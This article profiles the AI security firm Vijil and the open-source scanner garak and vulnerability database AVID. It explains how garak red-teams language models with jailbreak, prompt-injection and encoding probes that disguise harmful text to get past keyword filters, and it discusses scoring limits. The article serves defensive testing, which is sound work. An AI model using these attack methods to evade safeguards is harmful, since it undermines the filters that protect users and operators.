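# Vin Sharma, Vijil and the open-source AI security tools garak and AVID

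## Vijil, garak and AVID: who made them and how a scan works

Vijil is a company in Menlo Park, California, that sells software for testing and protecting AI agents. An agent is a program, built around a large language model (LLM), that can take steps on its own, such as searching a database or booking a flight. An LLM is an AI model that is trained on text and answers prompts in text. Vin Sharma, Subho Majumdar and Zdravko Pantic founded the company in 2023. Majumdar also co-founded the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public, volunteer-run record of failures in AI systems, and co-wrote the paper on garak, a free, open-source program that tests LLMs and applications built on them for known weaknesses. Leon Derczynski created garak, and the chipmaker NVIDIA now maintains it.

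Vijil, garak and AVID all involve red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses before others do. They also have people in common, but that doesn't mean they share software. Asking how much Vijil's commercial testing relies on the open-source work requires some knowledge of each project.

### Sharma and the company

Sharma worked in infrastructure and open-source software before moving into AI testing. A biography for MLconf, a machine learning conference, was written while Sharma was vice president of engineering at Foursquare, a location-data company. Before that, Sharma was general manager and director for machine learning systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and helped build a platform for deep learning models there. Earlier, Sharma led the development of cloud platforms for AI and analytics teams at Intel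 and held several product and engineering jobs at Hewlett-Packard Enterprise, working on open-source technology, Linux and operating system security. The swarm.work directory entry *Vijil* links the AWS work to SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running machine learning models, and says the Intel work was on open-source software.

Majumdar is Vijil's head of AI. The Org's *Subho Majumdar* lists a doctorate in statistics from the University of Minnesota and jobs at GEICO, Twitch and AT&T Labs. Less public information is available about Pantic, whom NeuronFeed's *What Vijil Does*, an aggregator's profile, names as the third founder. Vijil usually describes its founders together as senior people from AWS. Its jobs page more specifically credits them with the deep learning platform in SageMaker and with responsible AI practices at Twitch and the software company Splunk.

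Vijil introduced itself publicly on 24 July 2024, when it announced $6 million from Mayfield's AIStart seed fund and Gradient Ventures, Google's seed fund for AI (Vijil, 2024). The announcement lists Derczynski among "investors and advisors", without specifying which. In November 2025 Vijil announced another $17 million, bringing the total to $23 million. BrightMind Partners led the round, and both earlier backers also invested. Arghire, in *AI Agent Security Firm Vijil Raises $17 Million*, called it a Series A, usually the first large investment after seed money.

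Vijil's first product was Vijil Evaluate, a commercial testing service announced in July 2024. Vijil's newsletter said that the service built a test suite for each customer's application from a few samples of the customer's log file and Vijil's database of over 200,000 prompts. It also said that the company had spent much of 2023 and 2024 "scouring research preprints and academic benchmarks" to build the framework. Some tests were public, such as the MMLU-Pro benchmark for correctness, and Vijil developed others, including tests for consistency and hallucination (confident invention of facts). Customers could use Evaluate over the internet or install it inside their own network. Vijil introduced Evaluate alongside Vijil Dome, which filters the traffic of an application already in use.

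Vijil has since expanded its range, and in March 2026 it presented a platform of three modules. Diamond now tests agents before deployment, using tests built from a profile of the agent, descriptions of its likely users and the customer's own policies. Dome monitors the agent while it runs. Darwin uses records of attacks and failures in production to propose changes to the agent's instructions, configuration or source code, which developers can review and apply. API Evangelist's July 2026 profile, *Vijil*, also lists a fourth product, Depot, which supplies hardened models and a secure proxy for connections between agents and tools. In April 2026 Vijil hired a chief scientist, Tim G. J. Rudner of the University of Toronto, whose research there is to include failures specific to agents.

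Testing is therefore one stage of the process that Vijil sells. Intellyx's *Vijil* (2026), a brief by an analyst firm that did not count Vijil as a customer, compares the dashboard to a project board on which agents move from discovery and registration through testing and protection to acceptance. The customer sees the result as a trust score, which API Evangelist describes as covering reliability, security and safety. SiliconANGLE's *Agentic resiliency startup Vijil raises $17M to safeguard AI agents continuously* (2025) reported that the score also reflects the defences the customer has set up. If so, two agents with identical test results could receive different scores.

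Vijil's programming interface has a section for red-team campaigns, which works through adapters, according to API Evangelist's *Vijil redteam API*. An adapter translates a general category of attack into the names that a particular testing tool uses for its plugins, probes or strategies, then converts that tool's findings into a common format. Vijil evidently designed this section to run more than one tool, but the profile does not name the tools, so it is not evidence that garak is among them.

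### garak and its licence

garak began as Derczynski's own project. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 10 May 2023, under Derczynski's personal account on the code-hosting site GitHub. The first release followed in June. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, set out the need for such a tool: people who attacked LLMs for a living learned their methods largely from Twitter and Discord, and to run an attack from a research paper they had to hope that its authors had published usable code. garak puts such attacks into one common form, so that a person with no background in the research can run them against any model.

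By December 2024 the code had moved to NVIDIA's account, and NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* included instructions for users whose copies still pointed to the old address. The project's site, NVIDIA's *garak*, credits the updates to NVIDIA and the community. NeuronFeed's statement that the Vijil team maintains garak is therefore wrong, or at best an exaggeration based on Majumdar's contributions to the project.

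Derczynski first published garak under the GNU General Public License (GPL) and had changed to the Apache License 2.0 by March 2024. Anyone who distributes a program built from GPL code must offer the source code of the whole program on the same terms. Apache 2.0 has no such condition, so a company may copy the code, change it, build it into a closed product and charge for the result. The company also gets a licence to any of the contributors' patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe. When it passes the code on, it must include the text of the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files it has changed. It gets no right to the project's trademarks and no warranty.

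These duties begin when a company gives someone a copy of the software. A firm that runs garak on its own servers and sells only the results is not distributing it, so the firm does not have to tell customers that it uses garak. The lack of a garak credit on a hosted testing service is therefore weak evidence of whether the service uses it. If Vijil shipped garak code in software installed on a customer's own network, it would have to include the notices, though few people besides the customer would see them. NVIDIA says on the garak site that many companies "have built successful products on garak", but does not name any.

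### One scan, step by step

The current edition of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* accompanies release 0.18.0 and reports more than 190 probes. It compares garak to Nmap, a program network engineers use to find out which machines and services respond. Nmap sends packets and analyses the replies, and garak does much the same with prompts.

To start a scan, the user types a command that names the target system, and garak loads a generator, the part that connects to it. Derczynski and colleagues defined a generator as any object that produces text when given some input, so the target can be a model on the user's own computer, a commercial model on a remote server, or a finished application with its guardrails and tools in place.

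The harness, which runs the other components, then works through the chosen probes one at a time. Each probe sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure. Some probes attempt jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own rules. Others attempt prompt injection, in which an attacker's text, sometimes placed in a document the model reads, overrides the application builder's instructions. Others look for leaks of private or training data, harmful content, false claims, and output that could damage downstream software. Newer probes test agents, images and audio.

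Most probes follow a fixed list. Derczynski and colleagues conceded that this can make an audit brittle, so they added adaptive probes. In one, a second language model converses with the target and writes each new message based on the last reply.

The user can also switch on buffs, which alter prompts before they are sent. A buff might lowercase, paraphrase, translate or encode a prompt, and it may produce several variants of one original. Security testers have long used a similar technique on ordinary software, called fuzzing, in which they feed it distorted input to see what breaks.

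Because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time, garak collects several responses to each prompt. The default is now 5, down from 10 in December 2024, so a default scan from then collected twice as many responses per prompt as one run now.

Detectors then check whether each response shows the failure. The simplest search for telltale words. Another kind checks that the software packages a model recommends exist, since an attacker could register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. Others are machine learning models trained to recognise, for example, toxic language or misleading claims. Derczynski and colleagues called the detection of failures "a severely challenging open problem", and warned that a keyword detector finds a single known issue and misses anything new. Vijil Dome also has detectors, more than 20 according to Vijil, but they check live traffic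 so that Dome can block it, whereas garak's detectors assess responses to a test.

At the end of a scan, garak writes a full log of each prompt with its responses and the detectors' results, a second log of only the hits, and a web page summarising the run. The user can sort the summary by various lists of risks, such as the top ten for LLM applications from OWASP, a software security organisation. Each list groups the failures under different headings, so the choice of list changes how the summary looks.

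AVID supplies another of these lists. Its basic unit is the AVID report, a structured record of one observed failure with its evidence. Users of garak can convert their hits into these reports and submit them. Derczynski and colleagues describe the database as an open, non-profit community archive that helps to map LLM security.

### What a failure rate measures

Suppose a probe has 100 prompts and garak collects 5 responses to each, for a total of 500. If the detector flags 40 of them, the failure rate is 40 ÷ 500, or 8%. garak would show the row as 460/500, the acceptable responses over the total, and mark it as a fail. It would also mark the row as a fail if the detector flagged only one response.

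Very different systems can produce the same 8%, so the figure doesn't mean that a system is "92% safe". If 8 of the 100 prompts worked all 5 times, an attacker who has one of them can expect it to work every time, and the developer has a short list to fix. If 40 of the 100 prompts worked once each, those prompts work only occasionally, but an attacker can succeed by retrying them.

The rate also depends on which prompts are used. Adding 100 more that the system always handles well would lower it to 40 in 1,000, or 4%, even though the system hasn't changed. The prompts are not a random sample of what the system will receive in use, so the rate doesn't show how often it will fail there. The detector also makes mistakes. If 10 of the 40 flags were false alarms and the detector missed 20 real failures among the other 460 responses, there would be 50 real failures, a true rate of 10%.

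Statistics can deal with part of this. Release 0.14.1 of garak added bootstrap confidence intervals, according to AppSec Santa, a site about security tools. These are calculated by resampling the results many times to see how much the rate varies. For the invented scan, the textbook formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 5.6% to 10.4% if all 500 responses are independent, but five answers to the same prompt seldom are. If 8 prompts account for all 40 failures, the scan amounts to 100 observations, and the interval widens to about 2.7% to 13.3%. Even the wider interval covers only prompts like the ones in the test. An attack of a kind that no probe contains could succeed every time without changing the measured failure rate.

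A good result can also mislead. NVIDIA gives an example comparing two OpenAI models on prompts disguised by text encodings. The older and weaker model, text-babbage-001, failed on only two of the encodings, while ChatGPT was much more susceptible. NVIDIA does not explain the gap, but the older model probably could not decode most of the text. Its better score would then reflect a lack of ability and would not make it a safer basis for a product.

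## What the papers, code and database records show

Most of the documented ties between Vijil, garak and AVID involve Subho Majumdar, and the oldest dates from before he worked at Vijil. Majumdar announced the first version of the AVID database in *Introducing AVID v0.1* while he was a machine learning scientist at Twitch, where he led applied work on responsible AI. The biography under the post lists AVID among several nonprofit projects he had founded. The post is undated, but Majumdar wrote in *What's New in AVID* in 2026 that the database had launched more than three years earlier.

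garak took up AVID's categories within about two months of its start. Safety, a company that checks Python packages for security flaws, reprints garak's early release notes in sequence but without dates. One early release labelled garak's probes with AVID categories. The next carried a Fourth of July greeting, almost certainly for 2023, since Derczynski had opened the code repository that May. The release after that let users report vulnerabilities to AVID, and the following one credited the account shubhobm for "integrated vulnerability reporting". The account is very probably Majumdar's, because the name fits and because he helped to announce the feature. He did so with Derczynski and Carol Anderson, AVID's machine learning lead.

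It is hard to tell whether this work came before or after Vijil's founding, which NeuronFeed dates only to 2023, without a month. The biographies in the announcement suggest an early date, since Derczynski's lists him as a professor in Washington and Copenhagen and does not mention NVIDIA, and Majumdar's does not mention Vijil. But Vijil wrote that it had spent "the better part of 2023 and 2024" on its testing framework, which, taken literally, would mean the company began work at about the time garak gained its AVID features. The two probably overlapped. The link was in place before Vijil introduced itself publicly in July 2024, because the garak paper described it a month earlier.

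Majumdar gave a vijil.ai address on that paper. Three of the other authors gave NVIDIA addresses, and the fourth, Nanna Inie, gave one at the IT University of Copenhagen. The paper is the strongest of the personal ties because it shows that a Vijil founder worked on garak's public description while at the company. It doesn't show which parts of the program he wrote or what software Vijil's service runs.

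### From a scan to an AVID report

The link between garak and AVID starts with tags in garak's code. Each probe has a list of them, written in a format from MISP, an open-source platform that security teams use to share information about threats. AVID's documentation gives the example of a probe that tries to make a model output the EICAR signature, a harmless string used to test antivirus programs, which treat it as malware. The probe has two AVID tags, Information Leak and Adversarial Example. Another probe, for bullying, has one tag for AVID's category E0301, Toxicity, and one from a separate scheme called Language Model Risk Cards. Detectors can also have tags.

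A developer chooses a probe's tags when writing it, so the tags describe what the probe looks for and don't change with a model's behavior. The categories once came only from AVID, but NVIDIA now also tags probes with categories from OWASP, the EU AI Act and CWE (a public list of types of software weakness), among others. Users can select probes by tag, for instance to run only those related to one OWASP risk.

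Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar, in *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*, went through the remaining steps with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model:

1. The user runs garak's encoding probes on the model. These disguise text, such as racist material, and ask the model to decode it, which can get the text past filters that look for keywords.
2. garak writes a log of the scan and prints the name of the log file.
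3. The user runs garak a second time with the option "-r" and that file name. garak then uses avidtools, AVID's own Python package, to turn the log into a file of AVID reports.
4. The user submits the reports through a form on AVID's website.

The announcement said users would soon be able to submit from the command line. By June 2024, according to Derczynski and colleagues, garak could automatically upload any or all of a run's findings to AVID if the user chose. The two accounts most likely differ because the upload feature came after the announcement. With either method, a person decides whether to send anything, so AVID holds only the scans someone wanted to publish. garak's reference documentation still includes a module for AVID reports.

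None of these steps checks the detectors' results, so a false alarm goes into the log and then into the report. Majumdar evidently contributed the code that passes results from garak to AVID, which is good evidence of cooperation between the two open projects. The steps don't use Vijil's software or otherwise depend on the company.

### Reports and vulnerabilities

AVID has kept vulnerability entries from the start, along with reports of single failures. A vulnerability entry covers a failure that recurs, and Majumdar compared it to a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software flaws that security teams use worldwide. If one tester got one chatbot to reveal a customer's address, that would go in a report. A general tendency of chatbots to reveal personal data under a certain kind of questioning would be a vulnerability, and many reports could support it. The first version of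 the database had 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports.

Majumdar intended the database to hold enough detail for others to repeat an evaluation: information about the model, measures of the harm, benchmarks, and any known ways to reduce the problem. A report made from a garak scan takes the model's details, the prompts and the evaluation results from the scan's log.

AVID's *Database* now sorts reports into four types by how much quantitative evidence they have. An Issue is based on one sample or a handful. An Advisory is a qualitative judgement that draws on several incidents. A Measurement has data and a metric, and a Detection is a Measurement that a threshold or a statistical test has shown to be critical. AVID files garak scans as Measurements. This is sensible, because garak counts a single bad response as a fail, which is far too low a bar for calling a failure critical. None of the first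 175 reports on AVID's list for 2026 is a Detection.

AVID belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a US nonprofit, not to Vijil. AVID's group on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, has 13 members, including Majumdar, Derczynski and Anderson. The member list doesn't include roles or employers, but it shows that Derczynski, garak's creator, has a direct tie to AVID that doesn't depend on Vijil.

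### The 2026 rebuild

AVID originally covered all kinds of machine learning. In 2026 Majumdar announced that it would cover only general-purpose AI: generative models whose weights anyone can download, closed systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tools and libraries that developers use with them, and finished applications and agents. AVID kept its older records but marked them as legacy entries. Majumdar's reason was that many serious failures now arise in the system around a model. One of his examples is a flaw in the program GPT Academic that could let an attacker use a prompt to run code on the host computer.

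The release added 277 reports from four groups of sources:

- CVE entries for flaws in AI software, which AVID took from the security digests of a firm called Mileva
- red-teaming results from garak, from the evaluation framework Inspect AI and from 0DIN's jailbreak scans
- CVE entries for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent
- failures that Wiz, The Browser Company and Mindgard had reported

The reports on the 2026 list are very different kinds of evidence. The first 58 all have CVE numbers, and most describe conventional software bugs, such as missing permission checks, in programs used for AI. The next 66 describe jailbreaks and prompt injections, with names such as "Haiku of Love" and "Fashion Design Recipe". The garak scans come after these.

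At least 51 reports, about 18% of the 277, come from garak scans of a single model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All are dated 20 February 2026, and each covers one probe. Fifteen of them differ only in the encoding used to disguise the prompt, from Morse code to Braille. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many separate problems AVID has found. With more than 190 probes available, a thorough scan of one more model could add well over a hundred reports. The titles include the model and the probe but not the result, so a reader has to open a report to learn whether the model did badly. They also don't identify who ran the scans, and Majumdar's two roles are not enough reason to credit them to Vijil.

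AVID also expanded the avidtools package, which can now import garak scans, Inspect AI results, case studies from MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and entries from the US government's vulnerability database. Another new tool takes a web address and drafts a report from the page. Majumdar explained that almost all early contributors had disliked filling in a long form. Since June 2023 AVID has also had a small application on Hugging Face that drafts a report from a link to a research paper. Such tools should bring in more reports, though an automatic summary of a web page is weaker evidence than a scan log containing the prompts and responses.

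The original AVID sorted every record by its own scheme, which had two views. The view for auditors divided harms into security, ethics and performance, while the view for developers followed the stages of building an AI system. That scheme is now one of several in what Majumdar calls the Taxonomy Library. Security teams can also sort records by CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, or by MITRE ATLAS techniques, and organisations can add their own schemes.

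AVID has stopped adding vulnerability entries for now. All new submissions stay as reports because, Majumdar wrote, the field has yet to agree on what an AI vulnerability is. Two years earlier, he, Derczynski and colleagues made much the same point in the garak paper. They called the notion "nebulous" and argued that a response counts as a security failure only if it breaks a policy set by the application's builder. A model that writes malware on request is a liability in a shop's customer service but may be what a security laboratory wants. A scanner can record that the model wrote malware, but not whether doing so broke the builder's policy.

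This leaves AVID without new entries of the kind it had modelled on CVE. A CVE number lets a company, its suppliers and its customers refer to the same flaw and check whether someone has fixed it. An AVID report refers to a single observation, so readers have to judge whether two reports describe the same underlying fault. The gap is also a business opportunity for a firm that sells testing, since someone has to decide which failures matter for a given customer.

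### Who writes garak's code

Commit counts set a rough limit on Vijil's share of garak's code. In data from May 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded 1,287 commits (saved changes to the code) by 28 people. Its score for how widely the work was spread, which is one minus the most active person's share, was 0.264. That person had therefore made about 74% of the commits, or 947, and the other 27 had made 340 between them.

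The index doesn't name the committers, but the most active was presumably Derczynski, who started the project. If so, Majumdar and any colleagues from Vijil had made at most 340 commits, and very likely far fewer, since the 340 include commits by other NVIDIA developers and outside volunteers. Commits are a crude measure, since one may correct a spelling mistake and another may add a whole family of probes. The figures also don't show whether anyone else at Vijil has contributed, though Majumdar is the only author of the garak paper with a Vijil address.

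These numbers are further evidence against NeuronFeed's claim that Vijil's team maintains garak. The project's own page is also evidence against it, since NVIDIA names Derczynski there as the copyright holder and provides an NVIDIA email address for questions. The page lists Majumdar as an author of the paper that users are asked to cite.

### What Vijil's public code shows

Vijil publishes several packages on the Python Package Index, the main public repository of Python software. These packages show only part of its products, and they reveal least about the parts that matter most to the question about garak.

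The simplest package is a client for the evaluation service. A customer gives it a key, the name of a model and the names of the "harnesses" to run, which in Vijil's example are ethics and hallucination. The client sends the request, and Vijil's service runs the tests. The client could be identical whether the service ran garak, a modified copy of garak or other software. The word "harness" is not evidence of a link to garak, because programmers used it for testing equipment long before either Vijil's client or garak existed. The two also use it differently. In Vijil's client it means a set of tests on one subject, while in garak it means the part that runs the other parts.

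Anyone can download the Dome library, so more of it is visible. Vijil says it combines leading open-source safety tools with the company's own models. The sample configuration includes a prompt-injection classifier, OpenAI's moderation service and GPT-4o as a judge of security. The description doesn't list garak, which is unsurprising because Dome is not a testing tool. Dome does show that Vijil builds on other people's open software and acknowledges it.

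The best lead is Vijil's red-team service, which may support garak. According to API Evangelist's profile, the service's interface lets a customer start a campaign of attacks, follow its progress, cancel it and download the results. Each request selects one of the "supported red team tools", which the profile doesn't name. The only clue to their identity is the profile's phrase "plugin/probe/strategy names", which refers to the tools' own terms. garak's developers call its attacks probes and all its main components plugins. "Strategy" is not among garak's component names, so the phrase probably covers at least one other tool. garak would be an obvious tool to support because it is free and well known, and one of Vijil's founders knows its code. But this is an inference from vocabulary and circumstance, and a company could write the same phrase about other scanners.

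According to the documentation for Vijil's command-line program, requests for evaluations and harnesses go to one service, Diamond, and requests for red-team campaigns go to another. Proof that the red-team service offers garak would therefore not show that the tests behind Diamond's trust score use garak's code.

A customer could find this out more easily than an outsider. The command-line program has a "tools" command for red teaming, and the matching request in the interface returns a summary of each tool's capabilities. The program also connects to a copy of Vijil's platform in the customer's own cloud network, where the customer could look for garak's licence notices.

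## What Sharma and Vijil have said about open tools and commercial testing

Sharma has spoken often since early 2024 about how companies should test AI systems, but is not known to have publicly named garak, AVID or open-source red teaming. Criticism of open-source benchmarking tools appears only in Vijil's unsigned text.

### Sharma's account in March 2024

Four months before the launch, Sharma spoke on a call that Mayfield, a Vijil investor, held for corporate technology executives. Mayfield's *Practical AI* (2024) gives the remarks in the first person. Sharma began with the idea that "you can't improve what you cannot measure" and said trustworthiness was barely defined, let alone measurable.

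Vijil's solution was a trust report and a score, which Sharma compared to a person's credit score. The score averaged eight dimensions, weighted equally by default, and Vijil expected customers to change the weights to suit their own use. An average can hide a serious weakness. An agent with 95 on seven dimensions and 35 on the eighth would get 87.5. If a customer gave the weak dimension half of the total weight, the same agent would get 65.

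Sharma also said that attackers have perhaps a hundred common goals and that any model should be tested against them. Sharma's example of a system that needs its own tests as well was a bank's chatbot, which should be checked to make sure it follows the bank's policies, doesn't recommend other brands and doesn't disclose personal information from the database it can read.

An executive asked why anyone should trust the score. Sharma replied that customers could see the measures, the individual prompts and the evaluations, adding, "That's not where we're withholding IP." He said Vijil would put most of its effort into fixing weaknesses, which he considered much harder than finding them because researchers had published far more on attack than on defence. By this account, a customer who already had a good free scanner would be paying Vijil mostly to fix the weaknesses.

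### The launch argument, premise by premise

In his short signed part of the July 2024 press release, Sharma writes that people cannot trust agents as they trust employees, and that agents "must earn our trust starting with a deficit". He also promises agents based on "open, safe, and secure models". In the unsigned text, Vijil commits to "open-source contributions to relevant projects" but doesn't name the projects.

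Vijil's unsigned newsletter post on the launch gives the fuller argument. Vijil wrote that companies hold AI applications back because they don't trust them, and that they can't build trust without measuring it. Companies could already use outside consultants, benchmarks or "vibe checks" (informal impressions), but Vijil considered all of these inadequate and offered Vijil Evaluate as the remedy. SiliconANGLE's *AI trust startup Vijil raises $6M* repeated the argument and called the existing methods "clearly inadequate", but it added no evidence, so it doesn't independently support Vijil's premises.

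**Trust must be measured.** This is a reasonable goal, but Vijil's own categories have changed. Sharma's eight dimensions of March 2024 became five areas in the July press release and four in the newsletter, and Vijil now uses three: reliability, security and safety. Vijil may only have regrouped the same tests, but a customer can't safely compare old and new scores without knowing what went into each. When Rudner became Vijil's chief scientist in April 2026, almost two years after the company began selling a way to measure trust, he said that the "fundamental metrics and mechanisms of governance" for AI were getting relatively little attention. Vijil was therefore still presenting measurement as a research problem.

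Vijil is right that consultants do not scale, because a person can't write and read 200,000 exchanges every time a developer changes an application. But people also do work that a fixed set of tests can't. In its summary of a study of people who attack LLMs, NVIDIA described red teaming as a manual search for new failures that complements automated testing. NVIDIA maintains an automated scanner and still uses human red teams when deciding whether to release a model.

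Automation also leaves the most important choices to people. In a post titled *AI red teaming design threat models and tools*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that red teaming has few established standards. Testers have to decide which attackers they are worried about and which software to use. Vijil co-founder Majumdar made a related criticism with Pendleton and Gupta in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), arguing that the practice had narrowed to finding flaws in individual models and overlooked the wider systems of people and technology around them. That criticism applies to any service that mainly sends prompts to a model, including Vijil Evaluate as Vijil described it in 2024.

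**Public benchmarks leak into training data.** Developers train models on text from the web, which includes published test questions and their answers. A model can then score well by recalling the answers. Similarly, a model may learn to refuse a published attack prompt but still comply with a reworded version. This is relevant to garak because some of its probes, such as those named after the RealToxicityPrompts and Do-Not-Answer datasets, use public research data.

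Private prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it. Vijil has to send each prompt to the system it is testing, so the company that hosts the model could record it, and customers who can see the prompts could train against them. Vijil Evaluate also used MMLU-Pro, which is public. New tests written for each customer are better protected. However, secrecy does little to fix most other faults in benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* scores benchmarks against 57 ways they can fail.

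Vijil has said that open-source benchmarking tools take days and cost thousands of dollars per run, but it didn't name a tool or show a calculation. Benchmarking tools usually give models a standard set of tasks so that people can compare their scores, which a scanner such as garak doesn't do. It would also have been odd for Vijil to criticize garak, whose creator was one of its investors or advisers.

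Like benchmarks, though, scanners can be slow because someone has to wait for every response, and pay for it. Suppose a model takes three seconds to answer. Sending it 200,000 prompts one after another would take almost seven days, and sending 100 at a time would take 100 minutes. That alone would make the run 100 times faster, the largest speedup Vijil claimed over "the next best alternative" in its press release. The model's owner would still charge for 200,000 responses, so at an invented price of half a cent each, the bill would be $1,000 either way.

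The speed therefore comes from Vijil's computing infrastructure and does not indicate the quality of the tests. A company with capable engineers could get much of that speed with free software. garak's documentation now has a section on speeding up runs.

### What the paid service adds

Vijil's advertised tests overlap heavily with garak's, as both cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks of personal data, toxic language and hallucination. Vijil also listed correctness, consistency, fairness, stereotypes, ethical behavior, copyrighted content and robustness to unusual inputs. Almost anyone testing an LLM in 2024 would have chosen several of these categories, so the overlap doesn't show that Vijil and garak use the same prompts.

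Vijil's database had 200,000 prompts, more than three times the 59,624 test prompts that MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives for AILuminate, the industry consortium's family of benchmarks. In its press release, Vijil also advertised 1.5 million tests, or about 7.5 per prompt, without explaining how it counted them. Neither total shows how many distinct weaknesses the service could find, since many of the prompts could be variants of one attack, like the encoded prompts behind AVID's Kimi reports.

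Customisation is a stronger reason to pay. Vijil Evaluate worked from a few log samples, which can show what users ask about but are unlikely to include rare and costly cases and don't contain the company's rules. Diamond now draws on policies and user descriptions, which are a better basis for customised tests. A company can also fit garak's free tests to its own application, since the documentation has sections on extending the program and on "Context-Aware Scanning". But it would need staff who know both the tool and the business, and Vijil's customers pay partly to avoid having to find them.

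The rest of the offer is service, including technical support and the option of a private installation. A firm can also run garak privately, but has to maintain it itself. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Vijil also audits each agent regularly and automatically writes the documents a company needs under the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. For a bank or a hospital, these documents could be more useful than another thousand test prompts, and worth paying for even if the underlying tests are no better than free ones.

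### What a customer can check

A trial from September 2025 shows why customers need more than the score. ngrok, which described the trial in *How Vijil built a trust layer for my first AI agent* (2025), is a business partner of Vijil, whose package includes ngrok's software for connecting a program on a developer's computer to the internet. The writer had built an agent that reads recent changes to a program's code and explains their value to users. Vijil's tests included requests for the capital of France, a previous user's questions and a confidential board transcript.

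The agent got a security score of 97.56, which the writer found suspiciously high. According to Vijil's report, one test failed because the agent, when asked to extract the locations of employees' phones, neither refused nor complied but produced unrelated information. The writer then checked the agent's logs and found that it was ignoring Vijil's prompts and answering its built-in prompt every time. After the writer changed the code to pass Vijil's text to the model, the score fell to 95.51.

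The higher score was nearly meaningless, because an agent that never receives an attack can't fall for it. The writer found the clue in Vijil's explanation, which counts in the service's favour, but needed the agent's logs to find the cause. A customer who looked only at the score would have thought the first version was safer.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how an agent that invents a plausible value can get the same benchmark score as one that calculates it, and how a low score can come from a fault in the test setup. It proposes checking results afterwards against the agent's steps, its output files and the code that graded them, all of which benchmarks already save.

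Vijil's customers can get some of this. API Evangelist's *Vijil evaluations API* lists requests for an evaluation's logs and for reports as web pages or PDFs, which fits Sharma's 2024 promise of openness. ngrok's description of the datasets as "proprietary" doesn't contradict that promise, because Vijil can own the prompts and still show them to customers. With the prompts and responses, a customer can reread the flagged answers to find false alarms and read a sample of the passing answers to find failures the service missed.

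The scoring is harder to check. The Mozilla.ai blog article *What do you mean by AI testing...?* notes that when an LLM judges the responses, the result depends on how far the user trusts that LLM, though users of a testing library can choose the judge. With garak, anyone can read a detector's code, replace it and run the scan again. A Vijil customer who can't do the same has to trust the judge's accuracy or grade the responses independently. Outsiders, such as a bank chatbot's users, usually see neither the test prompts nor the responses.

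### Proof for a particular job

Sharma's later statements focus more on whether an agent is fit for a particular job than on measuring trust in general. Sharma told ngrok that people trust an agent when "we expect the reward of delegation to exceed the risk of betrayal." Suppose an agent saves a company $5 on each task it does correctly and fails 2% of the time. If a failure costs $20, the company gains an average of $4.50 per task. If a failure costs $500, it loses an average of $5.10. A scanner has no information about these costs and can at best help estimate the failure rate, which is the same in both cases.

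At the launch of Darwin in March 2026, Sharma said developers "must prove to business owners that their agents behave as expected", as TechIntelPro's *Vijil launches Darwin for adaptive resilient AI agents* reported. In an August 2026 interview, Sharma gave the example of a gardener whom a family trusts with the lawn but not necessarily with the children, according to the host's summary in Tech Talks Daily's *Building Evidence Based Trust for AI Agents With Vijil* (2026). Trusting an agent likewise requires evidence for its own task, users and level of authority. Reliability means that it can do the task, security that it withstands hostile or noisy conditions, and safety that the damage stays contained when it fails. Sharma thought demonstrations and benchmark scores don't prove any of this for a particular business process.

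By this standard, a general garak scan gives useful but partial evidence, mostly about security. It can show that an agent agreed to make a forbidden payment, but not whether the bank's other controls would have stopped the payment or how well the agent does its ordinary work. A failure on a relevant probe is a good reason to delay a release, but a clean scan is only a weak reason to go ahead. Derczynski and colleagues would probably agree, since they hold that the application builder's policy defines what counts as a security failure.

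The same limits apply to Vijil's general tests, because a trust score based on standard prompts is also a kind of benchmark score, whoever owns the prompts. Sharma's argument therefore supports paying for tests of a particular job, but it gives no reason to prefer Vijil's general prompts to garak's.

Sharma's method for building job-specific tests starts with the people and attackers the agent will meet, the agent's legitimate purpose and the policy that limits it. In high-risk work, the policy should forbid every action it doesn't expressly allow, which makes some failures much easier to detect. If a bank's chatbot may only look up balances, any attempt to change an address breaks the policy, and a simple program can find the attempt in the chatbot's log without judging the wording of a reply.

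Vijil also argues that one round of tests isn't enough. Anuj Tambwekar, a Vijil engineer who spoke at a software conference in June 2026, wrote in the abstract of *The Trust Lifecycle for Safe, Secure and Reliable AI Agents* that "point-in-time audits fall short" because new failures and attacks keep appearing. A company can run garak every night, which covers changes to the agent and, if the company keeps garak updated, newly published attacks. But a nightly scan doesn't show what real users and attackers did that day, so the company also needs to monitor the agent in use, with Dome or another tool.

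## Reactions, other users of garak and independent tests

Vijil's ties to garak and AVID seem to have drawn no public comment from garak's developers, AVID's volunteers or outside security researchers. But outsiders have written a good deal about garak itself, and several companies openly offer products built on it. Those products show what companies usually take from garak, add to it and contribute back.

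### Companies that build on garak

The garak project welcomes commercial use. On its home page, it presents the many products built on garak as a reason to use the tool. It also states its aim there, to "lift the LLM security poverty line", the level below which an organisation can't afford to protect itself. A company that packages garak for customers with no security staff arguably serves that aim, even if it charges them.

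Of garak's other users, Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, has documented its use most fully. 0DIN pays researchers who find new ways to attack AI models, and it built a scanner on garak to track how those attacks work on different models. It released the scanner in March 2026 under Apache 2.0, the licence garak uses. 0DIN's launch post, *The AI security community needs better tools. Here's ours*, credits Derczynski and NVIDIA for garak. 0DIN added a graphical interface, scheduled scans, reports for large organisations and its own probes.

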